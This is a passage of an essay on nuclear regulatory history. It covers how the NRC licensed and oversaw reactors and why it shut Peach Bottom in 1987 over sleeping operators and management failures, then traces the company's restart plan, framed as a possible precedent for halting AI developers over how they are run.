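# Reactors halted over safety culture: Peach Bottom (1987), Millstone (1996 to 1998) and the question of a precedent for AI developers

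## How American reactors are licensed, watched and halted

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors and can order them to shut down. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control room operators slept on duty and their managers tolerated it. In 1995 and 1996 the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut shut down its three reactors itself, and the NRC then would not allow a restart until outsiders had checked both the plant and the company's treatment of employees who raised safety concerns. Neither halt followed an accident, and both were based in large part on how the company managed its people. They are therefore a possible precedent for whether a government could halt an artificial intelligence (AI) developer because of how the company is run.

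A power reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a turbine. The fuel becomes intensely radioactive during use, so the main danger to the public is that it will overheat, break open and release its contents. Much of the American system of licences and inspections exists to prevent that.

### The two licences and the control room

A company needs an operating licence to run a reactor. As the "licensee", it is responsible for the plant's safety. The licence's terms include the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, a federal rule that covers staffing and organization as well as hardware. Only individually licensed operators may work the controls, and one must be present at them whenever the reactor is running. Nobody may operate other equipment that could change the reactor's power without that operator's knowledge and consent. The 2009 wording of *Conditions of licenses* lets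 a company reorganize its quality assurance staff, who check its work, without asking the NRC first, provided they remain sufficiently independent of cost and schedule concerns. The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke the company's licence for cause.

An operator's personal licence covers only one plant and a specified set of controls there, according to *Licenses* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The eCFR defines a senior operator as someone who may both handle the controls and direct other licensed operators. At Peach Bottom, the reactor operators sat at the panels, and shift supervisors and a shift superintendent with senior licences ranked above them.

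The NRC tightened the staffing rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, also in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's core melted. Until then, a company needed an operator at the controls but could leave the senior operator on call, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. From January 1984, the NRC required a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor was running.

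The crew spends most of a shift watching the plant. In a circular to reactor owners, the NRC (1981) said it expected operators to know the state of the plant at all times, stay near their instruments and hand over formally to the next shift. It also wanted radios, television, games and reading unrelated to the job kept out of the control room.

A reactor needs alert operators even though automatic systems stop the chain reaction if temperature, pressure or power leaves a safe range. The automatic shutdown is a last defence, and an alert operator can notice a drifting gauge or a failed pump well before the plant needs it. After the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, international experts agreed in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) that an automatic system handles a complicated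 situation more reliably than a person. They added that plants might still depend on correct human action more than they should, and that an operator needs a clear view of the plant to start safety measures by hand if the automatic system fails.

The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Work Hours* (1980) summarized research showing that tired people miss visual signals, take longer to decide and make more errors. They also start to set their own standards for which signals matter, and ignore more signals as they grow more tired. If an operator sleeps on duty, the control panel may show nothing wrong for months, but the plant has still lost one of its defences.

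In 1981, six years before the Peach Bottom shutdown, the NRC issued a circular after an inspector saw two operators who appeared to be asleep at an unnamed plant. Although both men were in the control room, the NRC took enforcement action because *attentive* operators were not at the controls. It also faulted the company's management for failing to keep them alert. The circular repeated an older division of responsibility, under which the individual must take timely and proper action and the company answers for what its employees do on duty. Both the operator and the company held licences, so both could be at fault if an operator slept on duty, even if the plant was not damaged.

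### Who watches a plant

The NRC stations resident inspectors at reactors full time. In the late 1980s, most plants with two reactors had two resident inspectors. Peach Bottom had three by February 1988, when Thomas Murley, head of the NRC's reactor office, briefed Maryland's members of Congress on the plant. Specialists from the NRC's regional office made further visits. Murley's testimony is in a public file that opens with a memorandum by an NRC lawyer, Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*.

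Inspectors look for breaches of specific rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also wanted a broader judgement, so it created the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, or SALP. The NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024) gives a short history of it. Every 12 to 24 months, NRC staff graded each plant in seven areas, with Category 1 the best grade, and published a report. Taylor's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1996) describes changes that the Commission approved in May 1993. The NRC cut the areas to four (operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support), gave more weight to the latest six months and reserved seats on the grading boards for senior executives. Management was not a separate area, but a SALP report could criticize it directly, as one on Peach Bottom did in June 1986.

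The watch list came a little later. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that feeds its steam generators, and the NRC's senior managers then began to meet twice a year to pick out plants in decline. Travers (1999), in *Recommendations Regarding the Senior Management Meeting Process*, set out the list's three categories:

| Category | Status of the plant |
|---|---|
| 1 | Removed from the list |
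| 2 | Allowed to run, under close NRC monitoring |
| 3 | Shut, and in need of the Commission's authorization to restart |

Category 3 matters most for Peach Bottom and Millstone because it reversed the usual position, in which a running plant keeps running unless the NRC finds a reason to act. A Category 3 plant stayed shut until its owner had shown the NRC that adequate programs for substantial improvement were in place and working. According to briefing slides in the Gutierrez file, seven reactors were in Category 3 in July 1988, at Peach Bottom, Pilgrim, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah.

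The list had serious critics, some of them inside the NRC. In its 2024 history, the NRC recalled complaints that nobody could predict or repeat the process, and that the heads of its regional offices could override the outcome. Consultants whose review the NRC (1997) summarized interviewed NRC managers and utility executives, most of whom thought the listed plants belonged there. But the consultants also found the decisions highly subjective and sometimes slow, and thought the NRC relied too much on signs that appear only after performance has slipped. I would expect similar problems in any attempt to grade an organization.

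Reactor owners also monitored one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after Three Mile Island. Its review teams visit plants and rate them from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, so a company's executives could know that their peers thought poorly of a plant while its neighbours had only the NRC's public reports to judge it by.

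### From a notice to an order

When the NRC finds a breach, its mildest formal response is a notice of violation, which identifies the rule and calls for a correction. A fine, or "civil penalty", comes next. The most severe response is an order, which binds the company and can change what its licence allows or even stop the reactor. The NRC used all three at Peach Bottom, issuing a notice and a $200,000 fine in June 1986 and a shutdown order in March 1987. It normally acts against the company and rarely against individual operators.

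The NRC later estimated that a watch-list plant that shut for a year or two to fix its problems could lose perhaps $250 million to $500 million, more than a thousand times the Peach Bottom fine. A large utility can absorb a fine of that size as a cost of doing business, but not a long shutdown.

To let a plant run, the NRC must have "reasonable assurance", meaning grounds to expect that the company will run it without undue risk to the public. This standard is less than certainty, and the NRC can find it unmet without showing that an accident is imminent. Murley testified that the agency was "unable to determine" that it had such assurance for Peach Bottom.

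The same test appears in the NRC's licence conditions on emergency planning. If the NRC finds that the plans for protecting people around a plant do not give reasonable assurance, and the problems are not corrected within four months, the Commission must decide whether to shut the reactor. The company may argue that the gaps are insignificant at its plant, or that it has adequate interim measures. American reactor law therefore already allowed a halt for reasons other than broken equipment before 1987, though inadequate emergency plans are a different problem from operators sleeping on duty.

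### What a shut reactor still needs

The Peach Bottom order required the company to put its reactors in a "cold condition" and keep them there. In cold shutdown the chain reaction has stopped, the cooling water is below its normal boiling point (under 200°F, or 93°C) and the system is no longer under pressure. This is the safest state for a reactor with fuel in it, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, and pumps must carry that heat away. The decay heat is about 6 percent of the reactor's full power just after shutdown and under 1 percent a day later. The licence of one Millstone reactor barred its owner from moving used fuel to the storage pool in the first 150 hours after shutdown, so that the fuel could cool.

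Staff must also stay after a shutdown. The NRC requires a senior operator to be on site whenever there is fuel in a reactor, and another to directly supervise any work that moves fuel in the core. Even at Chernobyl, crews remained to look after the three surviving reactors after they shut down. A shutdown order therefore leaves the distrusted company in charge of the plant. But there is less heat to remove and no pressure in the system, so a mistake generally develops more slowly and does less harm.

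### "Safety culture", a new term in 1987

Both cases are now treated as examples of poor safety culture, but the term was barely six months old when the NRC shut Peach Bottom. It comes from the IAEA's 1986 report on Chernobyl, written by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). The Soviet operators had been running an electrical test. To keep it going, they withdrew most of the control rods, which slow the chain reaction, and disabled automatic shutdowns that would have ended the test. INSAG concluded that written procedures need the support of a "nuclear safety culture", but did not define the phrase. The IAEA later published INSAG's reconsideration of the accident's causes, based on new information, but the term was already established by then.

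INSAG defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), nearly four years after the Peach Bottom order. Under its definition, an organization has a safety culture if its habits and attitudes ensure that safety problems get the attention they deserve, ahead of everything else. This has two parts: the framework that managers set up, and the way staff at every level respond to it. INSAG conceded that attitudes are intangible and proposed to judge them by their visible results. It also expected every company to claim that it was already doing all this, so it provided a long set of questions. These were meant to help organizations examine themselves, not to serve as a pass-or-fail checklist, and they fell some way short of a standard on which a regulator could halt a plant.

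The NRC used other terms for this concern before it adopted "safety culture". In 1981 it linked the "professional attitude" of a plant's staff and managers to the protection of the public. *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987), its notice to the rest of the industry about Peach Bottom, likewise referred to "professionalism" and attentiveness. It is fair to call Peach Bottom a shutdown over safety culture, but the label came later than the order. The NRC's own definition of safety culture, adopted long afterwards, centres on a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals", such as output or cost.

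A "safety-conscious work environment", one part of a safety culture, is a workplace where employees feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, quotes an NRC comparison of two plants. At Millstone, employees held back because they feared reprisals, so the work environment was at fault. At Davis-Besse, employees did raise concerns, but the safety culture was still poor because managers left the problems unaddressed. Workers there found in 2002 that corrosion had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's lid.

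Many plants also run an employee concerns program, which lets workers report problems outside their chain of command, anonymously or in confidence if they wish. How well such a program works depends on how much workers trust it. Lochbaum cites a survey at the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey in which 15 to 20 percent of workers did not consider theirs a viable way to report problems.

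## Peach Bottom, 1983 to March 1987: the warnings and the shutdown order

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran Peach Bottom's two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, from a shared control room. Between March 1983 and February 1987 the NRC fined the company six times, and INPO gave the plant its lowest rating. The heads of both organizations also raised their concerns privately with the company's chief executive. Even so, operators were sleeping on the night shift by the winter of 1986, and the NRC found out only because someone reported it.

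Gallo (1987), in *Enforcement History*, listed the fines eight days after the shutdown order. He led the NRC branch that oversaw the plant.

| Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | $140,000 | Breaches of radiation protection and operating rules |
| June 1983 | $40,000 | A breach of the rules on containment, the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material |
| June 1984 | $30,000 | Heating a reactor too fast, pressurizing it unintentionally, and control rods that moved too slowly |
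| June 1985 | $25,000 | Poor radiation protection while workers replaced pipes |
| June 1986 | $200,000 | Withdrawing control rods in the wrong order |
| February 1987 | $50,000 | Dismissing an employee who had engaged in legally protected activities |

### The warnings, from valves to management

The early fines were for mistakes in running the plant. In January 1983 the NRC called the company to a meeting because staff had left valves in the wrong positions, which put safety systems out of service. That November the NRC learned that crews were shutting reactors down by "scramming" the control rods one at a time, driving each one rapidly into the core. A scram is normally an emergency measure, but at Peach Bottom it had become part of a routine shutdown, according to the NRC's *Order Modifying License Effective Immediately*. The NRC issued that order with the fine of June 1984. It was much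 milder than the 1987 shutdown order, requiring the company to review its operating procedures and check that the people who approved them understood the limits in the licence.

INPO began to worry about the company's management in December 1984. Zack Pate, INPO's president, later described its warnings in a letter that Austin, the power company's president, forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline at the plant and told the chief executive and the chief operating officer that they were concerned about supervision, standards, accountability and "culture".

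On June 10, 1985, an NRC inspector on the night shift saw the Unit 3 operator sitting at the control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to trick the inspector into thinking he was. Murley later called this poor judgement and a negative attitude toward safety. The NRC met with the company and the operator 11 days later. It took no enforcement action but asked the company to describe how it would prevent a recurrence.

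The NRC had been stricter in 1981, when it took enforcement action at another plant over two operators who appeared to be asleep. It is unclear how many people at Peach Bottom were already sleeping on duty in 1985, but the operator's excuse was strange enough to justify a closer look at the night shift. The NRC seems instead to have treated him as an isolated case.

INPO returned in December 1985, earlier than usual because of its concerns, and rated the plant 5, the worst score on its scale. Pate wrote to the chief executive in January 1986 that standards were "unacceptably low". He also described problems with attitudes and with relations between managers and operators. At the meeting that followed, the company's managers were so defensive that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter about it.

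Operators then made a serious mistake during a startup of Unit 3 on March 18, 1986, when they withdrew control rods out of sequence. They have to withdraw the rods in a set order so that power rises evenly across the core. Four licensed workers made errors in the process. Pate met privately with the chief executive and the chief operating officer in April, partly because the company had not trained its operators on similar errors at other plants.

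In June 1986 the NRC issued its SALP report for April 1985 to January 1986. Its reviewers found no evidence that managers were improving how the plant ran. They described poor communication between departments, complacency about procedures and a "defensive attitude" among managers. They could not tell whether anyone was being held accountable. Three days later the NRC imposed the $200,000 fine for the control rod errors. Three Mile Island Alert, a local advocacy group, reports that the NRC first set the fine at $100,000 and doubled it because of the company's record.

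The NRC's executive director wrote to the chief executive that week and met the company's senior managers on August 1. In early November the NRC's chairman and executive director met the chief executive privately in Atlanta. By then the leaders of both the NRC and his industry had made the same complaint to him.

### Why the warnings failed

The company responded with the Peach Bottom Improvement Program in 1985 and a broader Enhancement Program after the meeting of August 1986. It put the manager of Limerick, its other nuclear plant, in charge of both sites. At the end of 1986 it gave one vice president responsibility for nuclear operations alone; his predecessor had also run the company's non-nuclear plants. Austin admitted in 1988 that these steps had not changed "the attitudes and the environment" at Peach Bottom.

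One reason is that managers dealt with each criticism separately. The NRC's reviewers complained in June 1986 that the company concentrated on compliance and neglected the root causes of its problems. For example, a company can correct a procedure after every fine without asking why its crews ignore procedures.

The six fines totaled $485,000, far less than even a short shutdown would cost. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), which regulated the company's prices, calculated that replacement power for the shut reactors cost about $5.9 million in April 1987 alone, though the company disputed the amount.

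Reports of problems also had to pass through many layers of management to reach the chief executive. A chart of the company in Gallo's file shows seven layers between him and the shift superintendents. In a later list of management failures, now in the Gutierrez file, the NRC wrote that plant managers had not reported inattentive operators to senior management and that the company had discouraged its quality assurance staff from identifying problems with management. The chief executive knew from outsiders that the plant was badly run, but the employees who had seen operators asleep had little reason to speak up.

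Some workers had reason to keep quiet. The fine that the NRC announced in February 1987, six weeks before it learned of the sleeping operators, was for the dismissal of an employee who had engaged in activities that NRC rules protect, such as raising a safety concern. The dismissal cannot have encouraged other workers to report their supervisors, though one dismissal does not prove that they were afraid.

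Limerick may also have distracted the company, which was building and starting up reactors there. Three Mile Island Alert, a critic of the company, reports that the NRC told a congressional committee in July 1986 that Peach Bottom was one of the ten most hazardous plants in the country, apparently because the company's attention was on Limerick. This is the group's summary of the testimony, but the NRC's own list of failures includes a similar complaint, that managers were more interested in new technology and new projects than in the daily problems of existing plants.

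The NRC and INPO were too easily reassured as well. The sleeping described in the shutdown order went back at least five months from March 31, 1987, to about the end of October 1986. During those months the NRC's chairman met the chief executive, and NRC staff attended two meetings at the plant about the Enhancement Program. INPO improved the plant's rating from 5 to 4, although it still blamed many events on poor supervision of the operators. Both bodies were reviewing plans, organization charts and past events, so they could easily miss what happened in the control room at night.

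The shutdown did not immediately end the defensiveness. On April 7, 1987, a week after the order, the plant's superintendent of operations wrote to control room staff that their "basic problem" was the NRC's "perception of our casual attitude toward nuclear plant safety". He told them it did not matter whether they agreed with the NRC's view, because they had to convince the agency of their commitment to safety.

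### The week before the order

The NRC's regional office received the report about sleeping operators on March 24, 1987. According to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), the NRC also heard that month that operators had sometimes left the control room area unattended, and that some had read material unrelated to their work or played video games. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the NRC had acted "on a tip".

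The informants may have been engineers from General Electric, the company that designed the reactors. Six of its engineers, all with operating experience, had worked shifts alongside Peach Bottom's crews, and the power company's investigators later interviewed them. They had seen the night shift and worked for a different employer, so they were well placed to report it. But neither the NRC in its notice to other plants nor Murley in his testimony identified them as the source or described an earlier complaint to the plant's managers.

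The NRC checked the report before it acted. From March 25, it kept inspectors in the control room almost continuously, with two on each evening and night shift. Its investigators began an inquiry at the same time and confirmed the allegations in the first phase.

The company's vice president for nuclear operations wrote on March 27 that he had received the allegation the day before and that it gave no names or times. He ordered that anyone who appeared to be asleep in the control room be relieved and suspended immediately and recommended for dismissal. He also told plant managers to see that "no such allegation can ever be made factually against our personnel".

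In May 1987 a lawyer for the company told the NRC that an operator had twice had to wake one of the NRC inspectors keeping watch during a night shift. The story had passed from the operator to a colleague, then to a company investigator, and then to the lawyer. The NRC's Office of Inspector and Auditor, which investigated the agency's own staff, interviewed people who had worked the shift of March 29 to 30.

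The operator told the investigators that he had seen the inspector beside the Unit 3 panel with his eyes closed and his chin on his chest. He had talked to the inspector to keep him awake, and did so again later that night, but could not say whether the inspector had been asleep. One shift supervisor had also seen the man leaning back with his chin on his chest, and another thought both inspectors on duty were struggling to stay awake. The inspector admitted that he had slouched and that his eyes had become heavy, but insisted he had not slept. He had left the room at about 5:30 a.m. to revive himself, as his instructions required.

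The investigators did not substantiate the allegation, but concluded that the inspector had been "in danger of inadvertently falling asleep". Computer entry and exit records showed that at least one inspector was in the control room all night, except for 27 minutes at around 2:30 a.m. The investigators also could not substantiate a claim that inspectors had distracted operators by socializing with them, because the worker who made it remembered too few details.

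This finding deserves some caution because the NRC was judging its own employee. The witnesses were not neutral either, since the NRC was investigating the plant's operators at the time. Still, their accounts mostly agree that the inspector was tired and fighting sleep. The NRC had expected its inspectors to get tired and posted them in pairs so that one could relieve the other, whereas Peach Bottom's supervisors had let sleeping become a habit.

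### What the NRC found at each level

Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director, issued the shutdown order, formally titled "Order Suspending Power Operation and Order to Show Cause", on March 31, 1987. It took effect immediately, and the company could argue for changes only afterwards. Unit 3 had to be shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already down for refuelling and had to stay down, although *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes both reactors as operating.

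The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), sent to other plants, gives the order's findings about the crew, supervisors and managers. For at least five months, one or more members of the control room staff had periodically slept or been otherwise inattentive on various shifts, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. They included operators, senior operators and shift supervisors.

An NRC official testified in April 1987 that a shift superintendent and three of the four operators had once dozed at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. Pate reported worse accounts from the company's own interviews, including one of everyone in the control room being asleep. There were also accounts of fights with rubber bands and paper balls. Some of these stories may have come from a single witness, and when INPO saw the interviews in December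 1987, the company had not written up any conclusions from them.

The NRC found that shift supervisors, shift superintendents and the plant managers above them either knew about the conduct and condoned it, or should have known and stopped it. The NRC therefore did not have to prove what each manager knew, because a manager who did not know had failed to supervise the control room for five months.

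These findings concerned only the plant. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) later blamed the company's headquarters as well, for failing to identify, investigate and correct the problem. The NRC did not need that finding to order the shutdown in March 1987, when the investigation was only a week old.

### How sleeping operators became an "immediate threat"

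The order was based on duties the operators and the company already had under their licences. Murley testified that NRC requirements prohibited operators from sleeping or otherwise being inattentive in the control room.

The company also had to maintain and follow procedures to ensure that staff did important work properly, including running the reactors. Its managers and its independent quality assurance staff were both supposed to find and correct unsafe conditions, but according to Murley, both had failed. The NRC's *Modification of Requirements of Order*, a later letter to the company, lists both failures among the concerns behind the shutdown.

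These breaches would have justified another fine. To justify a shutdown, Stello also had to show that the company could not be trusted to correct them, so he cited its record. The order listed earlier cases of inattention and failure to follow procedures, several of which had led to fines, and called the plant's history of attention to duty and adherence to procedures "poor". In September 1987 the NRC's chairman said the order had also recognized a continuing pattern of managers doing too little about problems the NRC had pointed out.

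Stello argued that operators had slept on duty for months and that their managers either knew or should have known. He concluded from the company's record and the new evidence that it should have been aware of the "unwillingness or inability" of its operations staff to obey NRC requirements, but had been unable to correct the problem. He therefore could not find reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, and wrote that the plant's continued operation was "an immediate threat to the public health and safety".

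The earlier warnings had failed to change the plant, but they mattered to this argument. Without them, the company could have said that it had just learned of the problem and should have a chance to discipline the people responsible, as its vice president had ordered four days earlier. After six fines and two improvement programs, the NRC had good reason to doubt another promise to improve.

The last step is the most debatable. In a single sentence, Stello treated a lack of assurance that the plant was safe as evidence that it was about to cause harm, though the two are different. The NRC had also allowed Unit 3 to run for a week after receiving the report, so someone at the company could reasonably have asked what had become more dangerous on March 31.

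During that week the NRC had its own inspectors in the control room and was still checking whether the report was true. Once it had confirmed the report, it could let the reactor keep running only if it trusted the same managers or supervised the crew itself indefinitely. I think "immediate" meant that the NRC could not justify another night of operation under those managers, rather than that it expected an accident that night.

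The order was about attitudes, but Stello does not use the word "culture" in the passages that the NRC, the Pennsylvania commission and Lochbaum quote. He wrote that an operator who slept on duty showed "a total disregard" for the job and a poor understanding of what it involved. The company later blamed a "station culture" in the recovery plan it submitted in August 1987, and traced that culture to its experience with fossil-fuel plants and to the way it had run reactors before Three Mile Island. The NRC had halted the plant on the basis of existing duties, evidence that people had breached them and a record of failed attempts to put things right. It did not first have to define a good culture or show that Peach Bottom lacked one.

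The NRC had ordered reactors to shut down before Peach Bottom. In March 1979 it shut five because of errors in the calculations used to show that their pipes could withstand an earthquake. Engineers could redo those calculations and strengthen the pipes where necessary. At Peach Bottom the NRC instead required a "detailed and comprehensive plan" to show that the company would run the plant safely and follow the rules, and the company had to work out what the plan should contain.

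## Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989: what the company had to change before restart

The company filed its first recovery plan on August 7, 1987, four months after the order. The plan identified three causes at Peach Bottom: poor leadership, too few new operators in training, and a station culture that had not kept up with nuclear requirements. The fourth cause was that headquarters had been slow to see how serious the problems were. But most of the remedies were aimed at the plant. The company proposed to replace plant managers, retrain the operators and work on their attitudes, hire more operators, and improve procedures and quality assurance.

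In April 1987 the company's chief executive, J. Lee Everett, asked INPO for help, and INPO set up a panel of five industry advisers. Pate, INPO's president, described what followed in the letter that Austin later forwarded. The company did not properly review the plan with the panel before filing it. The panel told Everett and Austin in June, and again in September, that they were failing to acknowledge headquarters' share of the blame. On August 28 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any improvement was unlikely to last because the company's basic approach to running reactors had not changed.

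Austin disagreed, and on September 10 he told Pate that a consulting firm had studied the question in depth and found the problems to be unique to Peach Bottom. The next day the firm's president told Pate that the problems originated at headquarters, and that he had made this clear to both executives weeks earlier. Pate was careful not to accuse either man of dishonesty, but he treated the episode as another example of senior managers who could not or would not face problems in their own organization.

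On September 14 the company's managers told the NRC's commissioners in a public meeting that the causes lay mainly at the plant, but the commissioners did not accept this. Austin later told a member of the panel that the commissioners' reaction was about what he had expected and was one of the necessary hurdles, though Pate thought it highly unusual.

The NRC suspended its review of the plan on October 8. It restated its reasons in the safety evaluation it published a year later. The company had not dealt with its inability to find its own problems and correct them in time, and it had not shown which cause each action was meant to address. Without that information, an inspector could confirm that the company had held a training course but could not tell what problem the course was meant to solve.

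### INPO's letter to the board

The day after the NRC suspended its review, the company announced that it would reorganize its nuclear operations. INPO was already reinspecting the plant and headquarters. It found many of the problems it had reported since 1984 and again gave Peach Bottom a 5, INPO's lowest rating. On October 29 its team presented the results to Everett and nearly all of his senior nuclear managers. Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

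On January 11, 1988, Pate took the matter to the board in a 12-page letter to Robert Harrison, who chaired its special committee on nuclear oversight. Pate listed 31 events since December 1984 and concluded that overall responsibility lay with the company's headquarters.

Much of Pate's case concerned how managers responded to bad news. In early December 1987 the company had refused to let INPO see the records of its own investigation into the sleeping operators. Austin gave way only after a long telephone call in which Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to know the facts. INPO's reviewer found about seven inches of interview records, which described misconduct well beyond the control room. One witness reported seeing a worker in the radioactive waste control room asleep on a table under a coat. Another said that a control room crew had thrown out a quality assurance inspector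 who was there to watch the shift change, and had later laughed about it. These allegations were unproven, and Pate's first recommendation was that the company analyse them.

He also identified the people who had reported the operators to the NRC as the six General Electric engineers the company had hired in late 1986 to make its crews more professional. According to Pate, they went to the NRC only after they had told the company's managers about the operators' conduct and nothing had improved.

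The company's best defence was that Limerick had good ratings under the same headquarters, and should have been in trouble too if headquarters was at fault. Pate replied that new plants had done well at every utility that also owned older ones, because companies sent proven people to start them up. He thought Limerick's results made headquarters look better than it was, and that Peach Bottom reflected its true quality. A few years of good results at a new plant could not show who was right, but INPO had also examined headquarters directly in October and found many problems.

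Pate also objected to how the company had assigned blame. Shift superintendents, supervisors, operators and the plant manager had lost their jobs or faced other discipline, while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He did not object to the discipline itself, but he warned that operators at Peach Bottom would conclude that the company had made them scapegoats, and that operators around the country would agree.

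Pate expected little from the reorganization, since most of the managers in important positions had been ineffective for years and had only received new titles. He thought one outsider at the top of the nuclear organization would not be enough to change the company's standards, and he wanted the company to bring in enough new people to do so.

Pate's most unusual complaint was that the company planned too much outside checking. It had put quality control staff on every shift to watch the operators, enlarged the quality assurance department, expanded an independent review board and planned to hire experts to advise a new committee of directors. It also proposed programs to assess whether all these reviewers were effective. Pate accepted that some of this was necessary, but he thought so much checking would convince employees that top management had no faith in its own supervisors. It would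 also weaken the supervisors, whose authority the company needed to restore. He cited the General Electric engineers as an example, because the operators had resented them and had probably behaved worse as a result.

That example also counts against Pate, because the outsiders exposed the sleeping, though they may have annoyed the crews. His argument is more convincing for a company that already has supervisors it can trust, which Peach Bottom did not have when the NRC shut it down.

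INPO had no power to order changes, so Pate asked the company to show the letter to people who could put pressure on it: the plant's insurer, its co-owners, and senior NRC officials, including the chairman. He also sent a copy for each board member. When Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29, he wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues", but accepted that he and the rest of senior management were fully responsible for the company's inadequate response to its problems. He said the company was looking for someone from outside to lead its nuclear operations.

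### The change at the top

Austin resigned on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert. Everett was still in office nine days later, when Philadelphia Electric Company filed the second half of its new plan, the *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*. In an open letter at the front, he told employees that changes in a company's culture "must start at the very top". Both men retired in March. Joseph Paquette became chairman, president and chief executive, and Corbin McNeill took charge of nuclear operations. His predecessor moved to Limerick to finish building its second reactor.

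The NRC had not ordered anyone at headquarters to leave, and the timing suggests that Pate's letter did more than the shutdown order to force out the two executives. But other pressures were building in the same weeks. Pennsylvania had asked the NRC for a hearing, and in February the state's utility commission cut the company's rates by $37 million a year until Peach Bottom ran again.

### How the accepted plan worked

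The company filed the corporate half of the new plan in November 1987 and revised both halves on April 8, 1988, under its new leaders. The plan began with nine "shutdown issues" taken from the order. Six concerned the operators' conduct and the failure of supervisors, managers and quality assurance staff to correct it. The other three repeated criticisms of management that the NRC had published in June 1986. The company linked each issue to one or more of four root causes, set objectives for each cause, and divided the objectives into tasks with completion dates.

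| Root cause | Objectives | Examples of what the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters failed to see how serious the problems were | Clearer control of nuclear operations, better self-assessment and stronger independent checks | Created a separate nuclear organization and a nuclear committee of the board |
| Poor leadership at the plant | A stronger management team and closer supervision | Raised the number of management posts from 23 to 54 and put a shift manager over each crew |
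| Too few new operators in training | A reserve of operators, and careers beyond shift work | Raised starting pay and entry standards and speeded up licence training |
| A culture rooted in fossil-fuel plants and the years before Three Mile Island | Stated values, with training and personnel policies to support them | Retrained operators and managers and revised discipline and performance reviews |

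For example, one of the nine issues was poor communication between departments. The company linked it in part to the failure at headquarters, and the relevant objective was to reorganize so that somebody was clearly in control of nuclear operations. Until then, the engineers and maintenance staff who supported Peach Bottom had belonged to departments that served all the company's power plants, including fossil-fuel plants. The company moved them into a single nuclear organization under an executive with no other duties. It also removed two positions from the chain of command, put a vice president at the plant with authority over nearly everyone who worked there, and drew up agreements on which department was responsible for what in nine areas, such as budgets and materials.

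The NRC reviewed each of these steps. It found that the vice president would connect the plant to headquarters, and that the separate nuclear organization would adequately ensure management's involvement "if effectively implemented". It left it to later inspections to check whether departments were communicating better. The same condition applied to most of the plan. In October 1988 the NRC found that the company had chosen sensible remedies and carried out many of them, but it could not yet say that they had worked.

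Dickinson Smith, a retired rear admiral, took over the Peach Bottom site in May 1987, and the manager of the Limerick plant moved across to run Peach Bottom under him. Of the 16 most senior line managers, seven came from outside the company and only three from the plant. The company also created the position of shift manager because operators had been cut off from management, particularly at night. Six shift managers, all with engineering degrees and senior operator licences, now led the crews.

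Some of the changes dealt with fatigue. The old schedule had rotated crews from later shifts to earlier ones, and the company reversed the direction after a task force of operators and managers studied the problem with a sleep consultant. Operators told the NRC that they felt less tired. A shortage of operators had also forced the existing ones to work long overtime and left them few ways out of shift work, so hiring more people addressed both safety and morale.

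The company followed only part of INPO's advice on outside checks. It said it had adopted Pate's advice on monitoring and accountability and had hired a consultant to analyse the interview records. Once the crews had completed training and shown they were proficient, it replaced constant quality control monitoring with random checks. It kept the larger quality assurance department, the committee of directors and the review board, which now had three outside consultants among its nine members. The NRC approved of these bodies and noted that the committee of directors went beyond its requirements.

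### How the NRC judged a change of culture

The NRC had no accepted measure of culture, so it drew on management research and its own experience of assessing utilities. Its easiest check was whether the company had identified its new values and told employees about them. The company had published the values in its newspapers, discussed them at meetings and posted them on bulletin boards, and the NRC found this sufficient. The check did not show whether employees believed in them. The company planned to describe the behaviour that would show its values in practice, but would not start until early 1989.

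Licensed operators took a six-week course on attitudes, communication and working in groups, and shift managers took a four-week management course. Inspectors sat in on parts of the training and interviewed people who had completed it. The inspectors reported that operators seemed to understand why inattention was dangerous and what their licences required of them, and that shift managers appeared committed to putting safety first, then quality, then the schedule.

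The most demanding test took place at Limerick in a simulator, a replica control room where instructors can stage failures. The NRC wrote its own scenarios and put every crew through two. A typical scenario combined a routine operation, a failed component, a faulty instrument and a major failure that disrupted the whole plant. Examiners assessed the crews in eight areas, including communication, knowledge of procedures, operators' sense of responsibility and the shift manager's leadership. By January 1988 every crew had passed.

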